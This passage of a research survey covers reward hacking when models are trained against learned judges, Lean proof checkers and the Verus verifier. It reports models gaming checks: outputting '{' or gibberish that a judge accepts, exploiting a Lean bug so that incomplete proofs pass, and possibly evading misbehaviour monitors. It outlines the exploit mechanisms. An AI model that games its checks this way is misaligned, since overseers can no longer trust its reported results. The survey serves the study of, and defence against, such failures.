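The rule-based checkers compared the model's final answer with the known one. More than 99% of the answers they passed were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average. For example, they might not recognise that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes". The share of right answers they rejected grew with stronger models and harder datasets.

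Huang and colleagues then added a small learned judge to review the answers that the rules had rejected. They tried one judge as it came and another version that they had trained further for this job. On a fixed set of such answers, the extra training raised the share of right answers that the judge recognised from 49% to 62%. It also made the judge's passes more reliable, with 73% of them correct instead of 68%. The better judge should have been the better teacher, but it wasn't:

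| Checker during training | Best average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules and the original judge | 57.3% |
| Rules and the further-trained judge | 55.6% |

To find out why, they regularly had GPT-4o, a larger model that took no part in the training, score answers to 1,000 training problems. After about 450 steps, the reward from the further-trained judge rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply. The model had learned to output a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct. As in catastrophic overfitting of image classifiers, the training score suddenly improved while the ability it was meant to measure collapsed. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, but its scores agreed closely with those of human annotators, and the model's benchmark accuracy also fell.

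The original judge caused no such collapse, but it had a similar flaw. Huang and colleagues gave several judges deliberately bad answers to 471 problems. The original judge accepted 23.6% of answers containing only an empty symbol, and the further-trained one accepted 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model being trained was too weak to find the original judge's flaw. If so, a run without reward hacking doesn't show that the judge is safe to use with a stronger model.

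A different judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was much harder to fool, accepting at most 1.1% of the bad answers in any of the six main categories. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suspect that written reasoning gives an answer more chances to mislead the judge.

Many tasks have no single right answer to compare against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies medical and science questions, where a learned judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. It compares a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of decisions, with a strong one that agreed on 92%. It also measures the exploitation rate, which is the share of the criteria the model newly learned to satisfy, according to its judge, that the panel rejected.

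The stronger judge reduced exploitation, but the panel still rejected a noticeable share of the newly credited criteria throughout training. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy during training, because training changes which answers it has to judge. Similarly, a model trained against a monitor that looks for misbehaviour may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

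### A prover that exploited a bug

Proof assistants should be much harder to fool than tests. Most of this work uses Lean, in which a person or model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. But other software controls what reaches the kernel and reports the result, and a model can earn a reward through a bug in that software.

Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. Their largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of 658 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. A version with only seven billion parameters solved 13 problems that the large one had not. They presented this as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning, and noted that the small model often used an unusual technique involving the sizes of sets.

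Within days, users of the Lean community's forum found that both published examples of this technique were incomplete proofs (*DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion opened by Jiang, 2025). Each used a command called "apply?", which searches Lean's library for a way to finish the current step. If it finds none, it inserts a placeholder, "sorry", for the missing proof. Lean should then warn that the proof is unfinished.

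Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the fault to a few lines that appeared to prove a contradiction by combining the `apply?` command with a mismatch in the levels that Lean assigns to types. The technique with set sizes was a way to create this mismatch. In version 4.9.0, which Ren and colleagues used, the combination suppressed both the error about the mismatch and the warning about the placeholder. Lean never added the theorem to its records, so the kernel never checked it, but a program that only looked for error messages would count the proof as a success.

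Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reported at least three affected proofs and explained which checks would have caught them. Using Lean to list the assumptions behind each theorem would have worked, because Lean would have returned an error that the theorem didn't exist. Running a separate checker on the exported proofs would not have been enough, since the false proofs were never exported. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

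Training probably encouraged the trick, because every false proof that passed received the same reward as a real one. To be certain, we would need to know how often the model used the trick before reinforcement learning.

Vamshi and Yang (2026) found the same behavior a year later. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, they ran the small model on the Putnam problems and listed the assumptions behind every proof that passed. With 32 attempts per problem, four of the model's successes depended on the missing-proof placeholder, "sorry", although a text search for the word had found nothing. With 128 attempts, eight did. A more elaborate search method produced 11 such cases with 32 attempts and 19 with 128, though Vamshi and Yang don't attribute them to the method itself.

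Most of the model family's published proofs seem to be sound in this respect. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited all 438 proofs released from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 for miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and every one passed. The model's original paper had reported 439, so the developers may have withdrawn the bad one.

### Flaws closer to the kernel

People looking for bugs, often with help from AI, have found faults deeper in Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. For a request to extract one byte of a text from a position far beyond its end, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire text. A proof could use both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then use that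 contradiction to prove anything. The false proof also has to assume that the compiler is correct, so listing its assumptions exposes the problem.

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults in its kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the first required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and the fault did not affect Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. The second was more serious because it could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even through the recommended tool, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. A separate checker did not have this fault, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both.

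Someone had already used the second fault, with AI assistance, to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. A fix followed within an hour of the report, according to a developer's account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

None of these faults was discovered through reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning tries an enormous number of proofs and reinforces whatever passes, so a model that exploits a fault once by accident could learn to do it regularly. The same concern applies to bugs in neural-network verifiers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends using the strictest available checks in the training reward, not just for the final results.

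### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

The kernel can also work perfectly when a formal statement doesn't match what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. When n = 0, the left side of "(n − 1) + 1 = n" is therefore 1, so no prover can prove the statement for every natural number n, even though it looks obviously true.

Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. If its conditions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a combinatorics problem with this fault. They also describe how an AI system solved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

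Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. They found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, though some appear several times because the versions overlap. Half were in a benchmark that Ren and colleagues released, where problem files declared statements true without proof, so a prover could simply cite them.

These mistakes can raise or lower scores. Two provers solved none of 20 faulty problems that were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the problems, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, correcting problems that were too easy lowered scores.

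DeepSeek-Prover-V2 seems to have benefited from at least one wrongly stated problem, according to Rute and Zhu (2025). Yang and colleagues' audit passed all of the model's miniF2F proofs, but they estimate that 15.2% of the formal statements in the benchmark's test half don't match the original problems. This estimate is rough because it comes from an automatic comparison of texts, but it shows that a perfect score from the kernel is little evidence that the statements are correct.

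### Counterexamples for verified code

In verified programming, a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every input the specification allows. But when the verifier rejects a proof, its message often gives only the condition that failed. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained a model called TopoVerus to work out a concrete failure before attempting a repair. TopoVerus works with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

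One of their examples is a binary search, which finds where a target number belongs in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, "low" and "high". The proof needs loop invariants, which are facts that hold at the start of every pass through the loop. One faulty invariant was that every entry from position "high" onwards was greater than the target.

For the list 1, 3, 5 and the target 5, both variables equal 2 after one pass. Positions start at 0, so the entry at position 2 is 5, which is not greater than the target. The claim therefore fails at position "high" and should cover only the positions after it.

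TopoVerus writes the counterexample, an explanation and a repaired proof in a single answer. The reward depends on four things:

- Verus must accept the repaired proof for the model to earn the main reward.
- A second program checks that the model changed only the proof. If the model also changed the program or its specification, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the model could pass by weakening the specification.
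- The model earns extra for including the invariants of a known correct proof and putting each one after those it depends on. This part multiplies the share of invariants present by the share of dependencies in the right order. With four of five invariants and three of four dependencies in order, it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
- The model earns a small bonus for setting out its counterexample and explanation in the required format. If either is missing, the rewards for passing Verus and for the invariants shrink, which discourages the model from skipping the counterexample.

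In the earlier training loops, a verifier or an attack found the failing input. TopoVerus generates its own counterexamples, and nothing checks that the program could ever reach the states they describe. The model can even earn a reward for a false counterexample if the repair happens to work. This makes the explanations unreliable, but Verus still has to accept the final proof.

Sun and colleagues trained on 249 programs and tested on 471 others. The table gives the share of test problems solved in one series of up to ten repairs, without changes to the program or specification:

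| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on examples with ordinary reasoning | 39.3% |
| Trained on examples with counterexamples | 50.5% |
| The same, then rewarded for passing Verus | 53.7% |
| The same, also rewarded for invariants in order (TopoVerus) | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extra training | 55.9% |

The gains therefore carried over to new programs. Writing counterexamples helped most, even before reinforcement learning, while the plain pass-or-fail reward added only about three points. The average combines very different results, though. TopoVerus did particularly well on a set of programs with obscured variable names, which makes up more than half of the test problems. On 53 tasks from real systems software, it solved 30.2%, compared with 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

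TopoVerus's counterexamples also helped other models repair proofs. Sun and colleagues gave three models 118 failed proofs with either the counterexamples or ordinary explanations of the failure. DeepSeek-V4 repaired 23 proofs with the counterexamples and 14 with the explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 46 and 37, and Qwen3-Coder repaired 18 and 16. The 64.3% improvement that the paper highlights is DeepSeek-V4's relative gain, from a low starting point.
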